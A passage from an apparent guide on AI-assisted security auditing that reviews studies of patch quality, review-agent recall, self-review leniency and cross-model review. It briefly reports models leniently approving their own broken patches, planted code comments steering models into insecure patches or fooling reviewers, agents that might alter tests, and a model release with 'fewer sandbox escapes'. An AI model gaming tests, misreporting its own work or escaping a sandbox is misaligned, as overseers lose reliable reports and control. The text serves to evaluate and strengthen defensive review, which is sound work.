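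The basic check is a test that carries out the attack. It must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the patched one. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes a dataset with such tests for 106 vulnerabilities in Java programs. In *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), a patch must pass three checks: the project compiles, the attack fails, and all the ordinary tests still pass. The last check catches patches that block an attack by breaking the feature.

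For the invoice route, the attack test logs in as the stranger and expects "not found". Here is how five versions of the code would fare:

| Version | Does the stranger get "not found"? | Can the freelancer and the client open the invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | No | Yes |
| Hides the link to other people's invoices | No | Yes |
| Returns "not found" to everyone | Yes | No |
| Compares the user with the freelancer only | Yes | Only the freelancer can |
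| Compares the user with the freelancer and the client | Yes | Yes |

If the attack test were the only one, the last three versions would all pass. The developer should write both tests before asking for the patch and make sure the agent doesn't change them. In Claude Security, one agent writes the patch in a temporary copy of the project and a different agent checks it. The checking agent can run commands but has no editing tools.

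Passing tests can be weak evidence that a patch works. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of how well models fix software, which found that 31% of passing patches passed because the tests were weak. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same problem with security benchmarks, where a patch can stop a crash without removing the bug that caused it.

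Access control flaws often occur in several places. If the route that displays an invoice lacks an ownership check, the route that deletes one may lack it too, and testing only the first route would not reveal this. After confirming a flaw, /cso searches the whole codebase for the same pattern and reports each match separately. In a real example from *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), some model-written patches for a flaw from 2023 also protected a related delete function that nobody had known was vulnerable. The maintainers patched that function in June 2026. Model-written repairs were limited overall in the paper's benchmark, but for three other flaws, at least one model's patch passed a test that the official patch failed.

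Some findings need more than a patch. For example, deleting a payment key from the code leaves it in the project's history, where anyone with a copy of the repository can read it. /cso tells the owner to cancel the key first, create a new one, clean the history and then check the provider's records for misuse.

A second audit can't prove that a fix worked, because the agent may miss the flaw this time. /cso compares each report with the previous one and marks a finding "resolved" if the new report lacks it. It matches findings by category, file and title, so an unfixed flaw that the agent retitles will be listed as both resolved and new. The saved attack test is more reliable, and it will also catch the flaw if a later change brings it back.

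### How often AI-written patches work

In August 2026, the security company 1Password published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, which reports the largest of the patch experiments discussed here. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in the Linux kernel and Chrome. They chose flaws whose complete fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code. Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, under conditions that ranged from a single try to free exploration, with guidance that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Removing 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix left 6,080 patches.

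1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror* gives the breakdown of the failures:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
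| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. For example, Spring AI, a Java library, had a flaw that let attackers' text reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often blocked certain characters in the input, whereas a proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one. The models' patches might stop the known attack but leave the component open to an attack written differently.

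Wrong guidance about the cause reduced the share of clean fixes to 15%. With correct guidance it was 31%, according to 1Password's page, updated in October. TechRadar had reported 65% in August, and the page does not explain the difference. In both versions, wrong guidance makes patches worse, so a false explanation in an audit report can do harm even when the flaw is real.

The percentages are uncertain. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) notes that the two models graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, 248 patches shared an error with the maintainers' first fix, and the graders caught only 24 of them. Adding the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%, if the graders hadn't already counted them for another reason. Mierczuk and colleagues disclosed these problems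 in their paper, so the accusation of disinformation seems unfair, but their headline figures don't account for them. The study also has no comparison group of human programmers.

Other objections suggest that the study made the models look worse than they are. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which noted that some prompts required the wrong fix or prohibited testing. It found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack the researchers had supplied. Hussain's *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and overlooking earlier research, and mentions that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching project.

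A patch counts towards the 86% if it stops one known attack, but towards the 26% only if it closes every known attack path without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. A single attack test on the invoice route is closer to the first measure, so the developer also needs the tests for legitimate users and the search for related routes. These six flaws were much harder to fix than a missing ownership check, so the 26% doesn't predict how often fixes to the invoice application would succeed.

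Where experts select and revise the patches, many are good enough for important projects. OpenSSL's official release included an AI system's own patches for five of the twelve vulnerabilities that the system had found, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported in June that open-source maintainers had accepted 37 of the 64 public code changes from its project with OpenAI. A later Trail of Bits tally lists 2,036 potential bugs, of which 1,357 were confirmed and 466 had a fix merged. These numbers don't show how many patches the engineers discarded or rewrote first. Mierczuk and colleagues, quoted by Wheeler, argue that checking a complex patch properly takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one.

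## Which vulnerabilities the audit misses

Filtering, verifying and patching can't help with a flaw that the agent never reports, and the owner sees the same short report that a safe application would produce. Measuring how often agents miss flaws requires code with known flaws. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) built such a test from past vulnerabilities at Airbnb, where they work, and describe it in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*.

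### Turning fixed vulnerabilities into test cases

Airbnb keeps a ticket for each confirmed vulnerability reported by bug bounty researchers, hired penetration testers or its own engineers. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri selected tickets that linked to a fix in the application's code. The flaw must be in the code just before the fix is merged and gone just after, so the last version before the fix is a real program with at least one known flaw that nobody had to plant.

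For the repository review, the agent received the codebase as it stood just before the fix. To select the cases, the researchers had a language model look for the ticket's flaw in the code before and after the fix. They kept the 49 cases where the model found the flaw only in the earlier version. This check may have removed flaws that a model has trouble seeing even when it knows what to look for, so the remaining cases could be easier than average.

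For the change review, the agent received the pull request that had introduced the flaw. The tickets don't record which pull request did, so a language model proposed candidates by working backwards from the fix, and one of the researchers confirmed them by hand. The researchers dropped flaws that took more than one change to introduce, such as when one pull request adds unsafe code that is switched off and a later one switches it on. Forty cases remained. An audit agent in daily use will also encounter these multi-change flaws, which are probably harder to catch because no single change is dangerous on its own.

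The reviewing agent used the prompt that Airbnb runs on real pull requests or, for repository reviews, a longer one. It could read files, list folders and search for file names, but it had no tool for searching the text inside files. It didn't see the ticket or know whether the code had a flaw. A second agent, the judge, compared the reviewer's findings with the ticket and decided whether acting on those findings would have substantially removed the flaw. The judge could answer yes, no or unknown, and only yes answers count toward the discovery rate, which is recall on these known flaws.

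If the invoice application were one of the cases, the change review would use the pull request that added `get_invoice` without an ownership check. An agent that reported only the missing login limit would get no credit, even though its report would be correct.

### How many known flaws the models found

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

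| Model | Change review (40 cases) | Repository review (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5% to 67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2% to 73.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1% to 48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6% to 82.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7% to 32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7% to 50.7%) |

The intervals are wide because a single case moves a rate by two points or more. The researchers reported seven comparisons, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by seven, to about 0.007. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on change review met that threshold (p = 0.001). GPT-5.5 also led Sonnet on change review (p = 0.07), but Sonnet led GPT-5.5 on repository review (p = 0.29), so it remains unclear which of the two is the better reviewer. The researchers didn't test Sonnet's lead over Opus on repository review, where Sonnet found 35 flaws and Opus found 18. The same test on those counts gives a p-value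 of about 0.0006, so that difference is probably real too.

The results are also uncertain because the judge was GPT-5.5, one of the three models under test, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones at scale. On change review, it returned "unknown" seven times for Sonnet and once for each of the other models. If all seven had been "yes", Sonnet would have scored 50%, almost level with GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the judge handles some styles of finding poorly.

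The paper's abstract gives 57% for GPT-5.5 on change review and 69% for Sonnet on repository review. These figures come from another run, which used a prompt revised after GPT-5.5 studied the missed cases and suggested changes. None of the gains was statistically significant, and the researchers measured them on the same cases that had led to the changes. The paper also reports that Opus rises from 18% on change review to 45% on repository review, but only the second figure uses the revised prompt. With the original prompt, Opus's figure for repository review is 37%.

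All three models did better with a whole codebase than with a single change, largely because the prompts differed. The change-review prompt limited the agent to flaws that the change introduced and told it to miss a theoretical problem rather than report noise. The repository prompt required the agent to map the entry points, trace user input and check access control at each entry point, and it included worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb. It also gave the agent a set of files to start from. The paper calls these "modified files" but doesn't say which change modified them. If it was the later fix, the files showed the agent roughly where to look, and the repository figures would overstate how well it would do in a real audit.

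These rates all come from single runs at one company, and a second run could give different ones. The tickets also include only flaws that someone had found and reported, so Airbnb's results can't show how well an agent finds flaws that bounty hunters, testers and engineers have all missed.

### What the agents did when they missed a flaw

The researchers saved every step the agents took, so they could see how each miss happened. Opus 4.7 often did little or no checking. It returned an empty report without opening a file on 12 of the 40 changes, and it made fewer than five tool calls on 21 of its 31 misses. The empty reports were concentrated on small changes, such as a new feature switch, an extra parameter or an edit to a configuration file. In the invoice application, the change that let clients create accounts, and so read each other's invoices, could look just as harmless. On repository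 reviews, Opus made nearly three times as many tool calls and found twice the share of flaws. If the tool keeps a log, it is easy to check whether the agent opened any files.

Sonnet 4.6 searched much more thoroughly, averaging 25 tool calls per change, but it often stopped reasoning too early. In some cases it noticed a suspicious pattern, saw a safeguard nearby, and didn't check that the safeguard covered the code under review. For example, it might see an authorisation rule on a neighbouring function and assume that the function under review was safe too. An agent could make the same mistake with the invoices, because the route that serves the PDF does compare the user with the freelancer and the client. Asking the agent for the file and line of the check that protects the route under review would expose the error.

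Sonnet also described flaws as matters of style. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both noticed the same oddity in code that let callers bypass an authorisation check. Sonnet called it an unconventional way to write the function, which would have given a developer little reason to act. GPT-5.5 worked out that someone who hadn't logged in could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. Developers can guard against this problem by using the audit prompt to ask the model what an attacker could do with each oddity it finds.

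GPT-5.5 missed a different flaw, unsafe YAML loading, which Sonnet reliably found. YAML is a text format for settings and data, and some versions of the Java library SnakeYAML, when used with default settings, let the text specify which kinds of object the program creates. An attacker who supplies the text can use this to run code on the server. In three separate cases, GPT-5.5 opened the file that loaded YAML unsafely and reported nothing, so more exploration would not have helped. In other repository reviews, it used up its steps on neighbouring files that had nothing to do with security.

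When the models missed a flaw in a change, they usually reported nothing at all. The report was empty in 74% of the misses for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet and in 90% for Opus. The prompt listed kinds of finding to exclude and dropped anything below 0.7 confidence, so an agent that suspected a flaw but couldn't follow the data all the way was safer reporting nothing. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri consider this the most plausible explanation for the empty reports, but they didn't rerun the cases with a looser prompt to test it. Their prompt follows the same three phases as Anthropic's /security-review, which has a higher confidence threshold, so users of that command should expect similar empty reports.

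In repository reviews, by contrast, Sonnet reported about five findings on average even when it missed the flaw on the ticket. In one case, it missed an endpoint that leaked private messages but reported missing authorisation checks on five related endpoints of the same service. *SWE-Test* (2026) criticises recall against a fixed list because an agent that finds a different genuine flaw scores nothing. This objection is fair, and Sonnet's score may understate its usefulness. But nobody confirmed that the five other endpoints were vulnerable, and a developer who fixed only those would have left the messages exposed.

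### The classes that all three models missed

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri list four classes of vulnerability that all three models consistently missed. They treat business logic and resource exhaustion as one class, but the table puts them on separate rows because the two belong to different STRIDE categories. The examples are from the invoice application.

| Class | OWASP 2025 | STRIDE | Example |
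|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic | A06 Insecure Design | Often tampering or elevation of privilege | A freelancer can raise the amount after the client has approved the invoice |
| Resource exhaustion | Part of A06 | Denial of service | A few enormous PDFs fill the server's memory |
| Vulnerable dependencies | A03 Software Supply Chain Failures | Depends on the flaw in the package | The PDF library has a published vulnerability |
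| Field-level data sensitivity | A01 Broken Access Control | Information disclosure | The client's copy of an invoice record includes the freelancer's private notes |
| Long data-flow chains | Mostly A05 Injection | Often tampering or elevation of privilege | A company name passes through the API, the database and a nightly job before it reaches a system command |

The paper doesn't give the number of cases in each class, so the miss rate for each class can't be calculated. Some causes of the misses are easy to remove. The Airbnb agent had no way to look up newly published vulnerabilities and no list of internal-only fields, both of which an owner can supply. The misses on resource exhaustion may have come partly from the instructions, since the researchers say both the models and the prompt were geared towards authorisation flaws.

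The audit can miss vulnerabilities that involve long chains of services. The agent has all the code it needs, but it may lose track of a value as it follows it from one service to the next. Semgrep found the same weakness in its 2025 test.

Two other tests give some support to the list. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found that agents were weaker on missing resource limits, faulty input sanitisation and repeated path traversal flaws in JavaScript code. It compared agents with Snyk's own static analyser, so an agent lost recall whenever it disagreed with the analyser, even if the analyser was wrong. Nohl's *Beyond Fable* compared four models on a financial web application. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a leak of bank identifiers, while GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, traced the identifiers from one service's reply through a log to a payout request. A model can therefore find a leak of sensitive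 fields, at least when a name like "bank ID" reveals that the field is sensitive. Opus also missed permission checks that had been commented out in five components. Gemma 4, a far smaller model running on a laptop, caught them.

The most detailed evidence is on business logic vulnerabilities. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 such vulnerabilities from open-source software. One was in Graylog, a log management program that lets ordinary users create access tokens for their own accounts. The vulnerable code checked that the caller was allowed to create tokens but let the request name any user as the owner. An ordinary user could therefore create a token for an administrator and act as that administrator. As in the invoice route, each request looks normal, and the only thing wrong is the relation between the caller and the owner.

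In each test, an agent had 20 minutes and a budget of $5 to carry out the attack on a running copy of the application, and hidden code inside the application recorded whether the attack succeeded. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 26.5% of attempts when it could read the source code and 19.7% when it couldn't. Six agents together solved 63 of the 132. An audit is easier because a correct finding counts without a working attack, so the same agents would probably score higher in a code review. The low rates are still a reason for concern, because this kind of flaw matters most in an application with many customers.

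The researchers also removed names, version numbers and other clues that would let a model identify the software. When they restored the clues for 20 of the vulnerabilities, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Models seem to rely heavily on training data about well-known programs. The security vendor Endor Labs had the same problem in a coding test. It removed 63 solutions because Anthropic's newest public model had recalled the published fix, according to *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. A private application that an agent has just written isn't in any model's training data, so results on well-known open-source projects may overstate how well models would do on it.

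### Newer models on changes that introduced real flaws

By late 2026, the models in the Airbnb study were no longer the latest. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight other models in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They used SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The benchmark resembles Airbnb's change review, but its cases were checked more rigorously. For most cases, the researchers ran an attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair, and required it to work only on the version after the change and before the repair. People judged the 48 cases that this procedure couldn't settle.

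| Model | All 265 flaws | Memory safety (125) | Logic errors (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% |

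The differences among the top four aren't statistically significant. The remaining flaws, which involve integer overflow or timing between simultaneous tasks, are in the total but not in the last two columns. One model family improved quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found.

The 78% here is not directly comparable with Airbnb's 52.5%, because the code and the instructions differ. The prompt for most agents in SecPRBench asked for every plausible failure, with any uncertainty stated, and didn't require a complete exploit. The projects are written in C, C++ and Rust, and nearly half of the flaws involve unsafe use of memory, which Python and JavaScript mostly prevent. The column for logic errors is closer to a web application, although a logic error in a browser engine differs from a missing rule about who may read an invoice.

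These models were less likely to report nothing. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl, the data transfer program, left a request's path pointing into memory that the program would later free. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four described a leak, meaning memory that the program never freed, and the GPT models described an ordinary logic bug. A developer who believed the leak report might free the memory sooner, which could make the real flaw worse. Yihan Yang and colleagues therefore gave credit only for a correct explanation. They didn't recheck all of these rejections by hand. Their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models tested, although a second model agreed with it on 96.9% of the verdicts.

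Recall also fell as flaws involved more files, from about 70% for a single file to under 40% for five or more. The drop remained among code changes of similar size, and it fits the long chains that Airbnb's agents failed on. Of the 265 flaws, 23 were missed by every model, and 13 of those were logic errors.

The same study gives a rare measurement of how much the instructions and tools around a model can affect recall. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside Codex Security, OpenAI's security plugin, its recall fell from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often returned no findings. When Opus 5.5 ran inside Defending Code, a set of review tools from Anthropic, its recall rose from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed. But it also produced 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, at about ten times the typical cost. The study didn't measure how many of the extra findings were real, so a team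 would have to decide whether catching about eight more flaws in every hundred justifies reading all the extra findings.

### Severe bugs in large codebases

The most impressive results come from searches of important software by models that few people can use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence, reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed, some of them in code that experts had studied for years. Public records for 2026 also contain 6 to 11 times as many reports of severe bugs at least ten years old as before, among bugs whose age is known. Only about 2.5% of the year's vulnerability records name an AI system as the finder, so it is unclear from them how much of the increase is due to AI.

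The 90.6% figure measures precision, because Lbath and colleagues had no way to measure recall on real software. A model could report thousands of severe bugs, nearly all of them real, and still miss most of the bugs in the code.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. It found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to build working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. At 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

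Mythos Preview found much less in curl, which several AI scanners had already checked. It reported one minor vulnerability and four false positives. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview could find. That may be true, but without a list of curl's remaining bugs, we can't tell whether the program is nearly clean or still has flaws that current models can't detect.

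By Anthropic's own measurements, Mythos Preview's successors have improved on it. Epoch AI reports that in a test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding crashes in open-source software, Mythos 5 made the target program crash 80% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes the cheaper Opus 5 as almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but well behind at exploiting them. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports further gains in discovery. Crashes are a convenient signal of memory errors, but a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoice doesn't cause a crash.

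Most developers also can't use these models in the form that produced the results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Organisations must apply to use Mythos. OpenAI's strongest models may be restricted too, since Rui Yang and colleagues recorded all 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra as blocked. Their task called for live attacks, and an ordinary code review may not trigger the same safeguards. If it does, the audit report should list the affected checks as incomplete, because a blocked search and a clean result both produce no findings. None of the recall tests above includes Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so their recall in an ordinary audit is unknown.

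Finding severe bugs in a large codebase doesn't show that a model has high recall on an ordinary one. Suppose a browser contains 1,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities and a model finds 200 of them. That would be a remarkable result, but the recall would be only 20%. At the same rate, the model would find two of ten flaws in the invoice application. The real rate there could be higher, because an agent can read all of a small program and the flaws may be simpler. It could also be lower, because the worst flaws depend on rules that only the owner knows, and because a developer may run one cheap audit while a large project pays for thousands of searches.

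An agent with high recall can still miss a serious flaw. The best models achieved close to 75% recall on SecPRBench. An agent with a 75% chance of finding each of ten flaws will miss two or three of them on average, and if the chances are independent, it will find all ten only about 6% of the time.

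## Choosing the reviewer: the same model, another model or another kind of tool

The most convenient reviewer is the agent that wrote the code, because the developer already has it open. The developer can ask for an audit in the same conversation, open a new session with the same model, or give the files to a different model, and the audit's value depends partly on this choice. In the invoice application, the first option means typing "now check this for security problems" as soon as the agent has finished the payment route. A new session removes the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same tendencies and gaps in knowledge, whereas a different model may have other gaps.

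### The same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The models rated the same patches both in the conversation that had produced them and in a new one. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see which patches worked, and calculated the chance that a working patch had a higher rating than a broken one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

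The errors were mostly on the side of leniency. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, and broken patches are where an auditor most needs the model to be strict. The researchers also planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one of these settings, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as its own earlier work.

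Stating who wrote the code made little difference. In a new conversation, ratings of the patch usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias seems to come from the patch's place in the conversation, so adding "a stranger wrote this" to the old conversation probably won't remove it. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably help either. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025, and the tasks were much shorter than a typical session with a coding agent.

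Another experiment found a smaller benefit from reviewing in a new session. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). The same model scored an F1 of 27.1% when it reviewed them in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could be due to chance. In the new session it also didn't see the original request, which may have affected the result. Still, starting a new session takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to audit in the old one.

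### The same model with a fresh context

A reviewer in a new session can still be exposed to the coding agent's claims, because comments are part of the files. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested models as judges of code in five programming languages and found all of them highly susceptible to superficial changes, such as a comment declaring the code correct. In the invoice application, the coding agent might have written "ownership already verified" above the query that lacks the check. An audit agent should treat this comment like a claim in the README and look for the line that checks ownership.

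A model can still catch mistakes in review that it made while writing the code, because the two tasks lead it to consider different things. When asked for a function that stores *n* numbers, it writes the usual code for reserving memory, and nothing in the request prompts it to consider how large *n* could be. A request to review that function does. Thinking about security while writing the code does not replace this review. In *SecReason* (2026), between 13% and 36% of working programs failed security tests on one benchmark, depending on the model. When the model's reasoning had mentioned security, the failure rate still ranged from 5% to 61%.

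Blain and Noiseux tested self-review by returning 89 pieces of code with proven vulnerabilities to the models that had written them. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable:

| Model | Recognised as vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 67% |
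| Total | 70 of 89 | 78.7% |

The main weakness of this test is that it had no safe code. The researchers asked directly about security vulnerabilities, and every piece of code contained one, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) shows how much including safe samples can matter. In its test of 78 vulnerable samples and 72 safe ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 72 of the vulnerable samples but also 31 of the safe ones.

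The code also came in isolated snippets, so the models didn't have to find the dangerous line in a large program. All five models are now old, and their ranking is uncertain because each had fewer than 20 snippets to review. Blain and Noiseux contrast the 78.7% recognition rate with the 55.8% rate at which models write vulnerable code, but the two figures come from different sets of code and partly different models. Blain and Noiseux also sell a verification tool, and a finding that models write flaws they can recognize supports their case for it. The experiment shows that self-review is worth doing, but not how well it would work in an audit.

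A larger test by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, included correct code as a control, although it covered ordinary bugs and not security flaws. Ten recent models reviewed one another's work and their own. For each author, there were 109 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Reviewers worked in a fresh environment, could write and run tests, and saw no information that identified the author. Six of the ten were clearly more lenient with their own mistakes:

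| Reviewer | Own wrong code accepted | Other models' wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |

For the other four, the difference was at most five points and could be due to chance. The three GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14% to 34%) than of other models' correct code (45% to 61%), so they were more lenient towards all of their own work. One plausible reason is that a reviewer interprets the request in the same way as an author with the same training, and so finds the resulting code reasonable.

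A model might also prefer its own code because that code is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measurements of self-preference for mixing up these two explanations. Cuadron and Gupta largely avoid the problem because they used hidden tests to determine which implementations were wrong. However, each model had already submitted its wrong implementation as finished, so the sample consists of mistakes that the model that wrote the code had already missed once.

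None of the ten reviewers did well, whoever wrote the code. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, Opus 5.5, rejected only 23% of the wrong implementations. The strongest models on SecPRBench correctly explained about three quarters of known security flaws, but their task was different. They could report every plausible failure without false reports lowering their recall, while Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had to accept or reject each implementation against a detailed request. An audit should therefore ask for specific failures with evidence rather than whether the code is secure, because the model's verdict may be little better than a guess.

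### A different model

Different companies train their models on much of the same public code, so the models may make some of the same mistakes. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts. Claude Code then reviewed the nine results and reported 17 types of flaw, nine of which appeared in code from all three assistants. This suggests that the assistants share weaknesses, but the prompt allowed at most five findings per script, and Claude Code reached that limit every time, for 45 findings in total. Any flaws it left out could have changed the pattern. Models that make the same mistakes when writing code may also differ in whether they detect them in review.

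Different models also make some of the same mistakes when reviewing code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* found vulnerable samples that every model missed, as SecPRBench did, and safe samples that every model flagged as vulnerable. Using better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, although its evidence for this comes from multiple-choice questions.

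Song's experiment puts a number on the benefit of a second model. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 57%. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64, or 43%. If the two models' misses had been independent, the expected share found by at least one would have been

0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) = 0.64,

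or 96 errors. The shortfall of 11 shows that the models tended to miss the same errors, perhaps simply because some were harder than others.

The gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. On the artifacts where both could be compared, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that isn't significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work. The 57% also uses the best of three Claude runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors respectively. Across the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Song's scoring software could credit a finding for naming the right line even if the explanation was wrong.

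Which model reviews which can matter as well. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 programming problems and had each model review both models' solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program. These are the shares that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
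|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five working ones. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 working ones, sometimes by replacing a sound method with a new one that failed. These breakages are another reason to have an audit agent report problems before anyone lets it change the code. Some of the repairs were trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program.

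In the Airbnb test by Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, GPT-5.5 found three times as many of the known vulnerabilities in code changes as Claude Opus 4.7, so Opus should not always be the security reviewer. Opus was better at programming puzzles, but that didn't make it better at security review. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also had different strengths in that test, which is a better reason to combine two models than their being from different companies.

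It is sensible to have two strong models search separately, then combine their findings and verify each one. A finding that only one model reports deserves the same check as one that both report, because the other model may have missed it. Models can also agree on a false finding, as when many agents endorsed a false OpenSSL report. If the budget allows only one reviewer, its recall on known security flaws matters more than whether it comes from a different company.

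Information from outside the models can help more than another opinion. Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request when they received no feedback, and 28% to 60% after a single message that verification had failed. For two models the researchers studied further, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times. Static analysers and attacks on the running application can supply this kind of information.

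### What static analysers catch and miss

Blain and Noiseux ran six common analysis tools on code from their earlier set, including 90 pieces with flaws that Z3 had proven. The tools flagged two of the 90, and neither really counts as a detection because Semgrep had flagged `strcat`, a risky function for joining text, rather than the integer overflow. GitHub's CodeQL flagged none.

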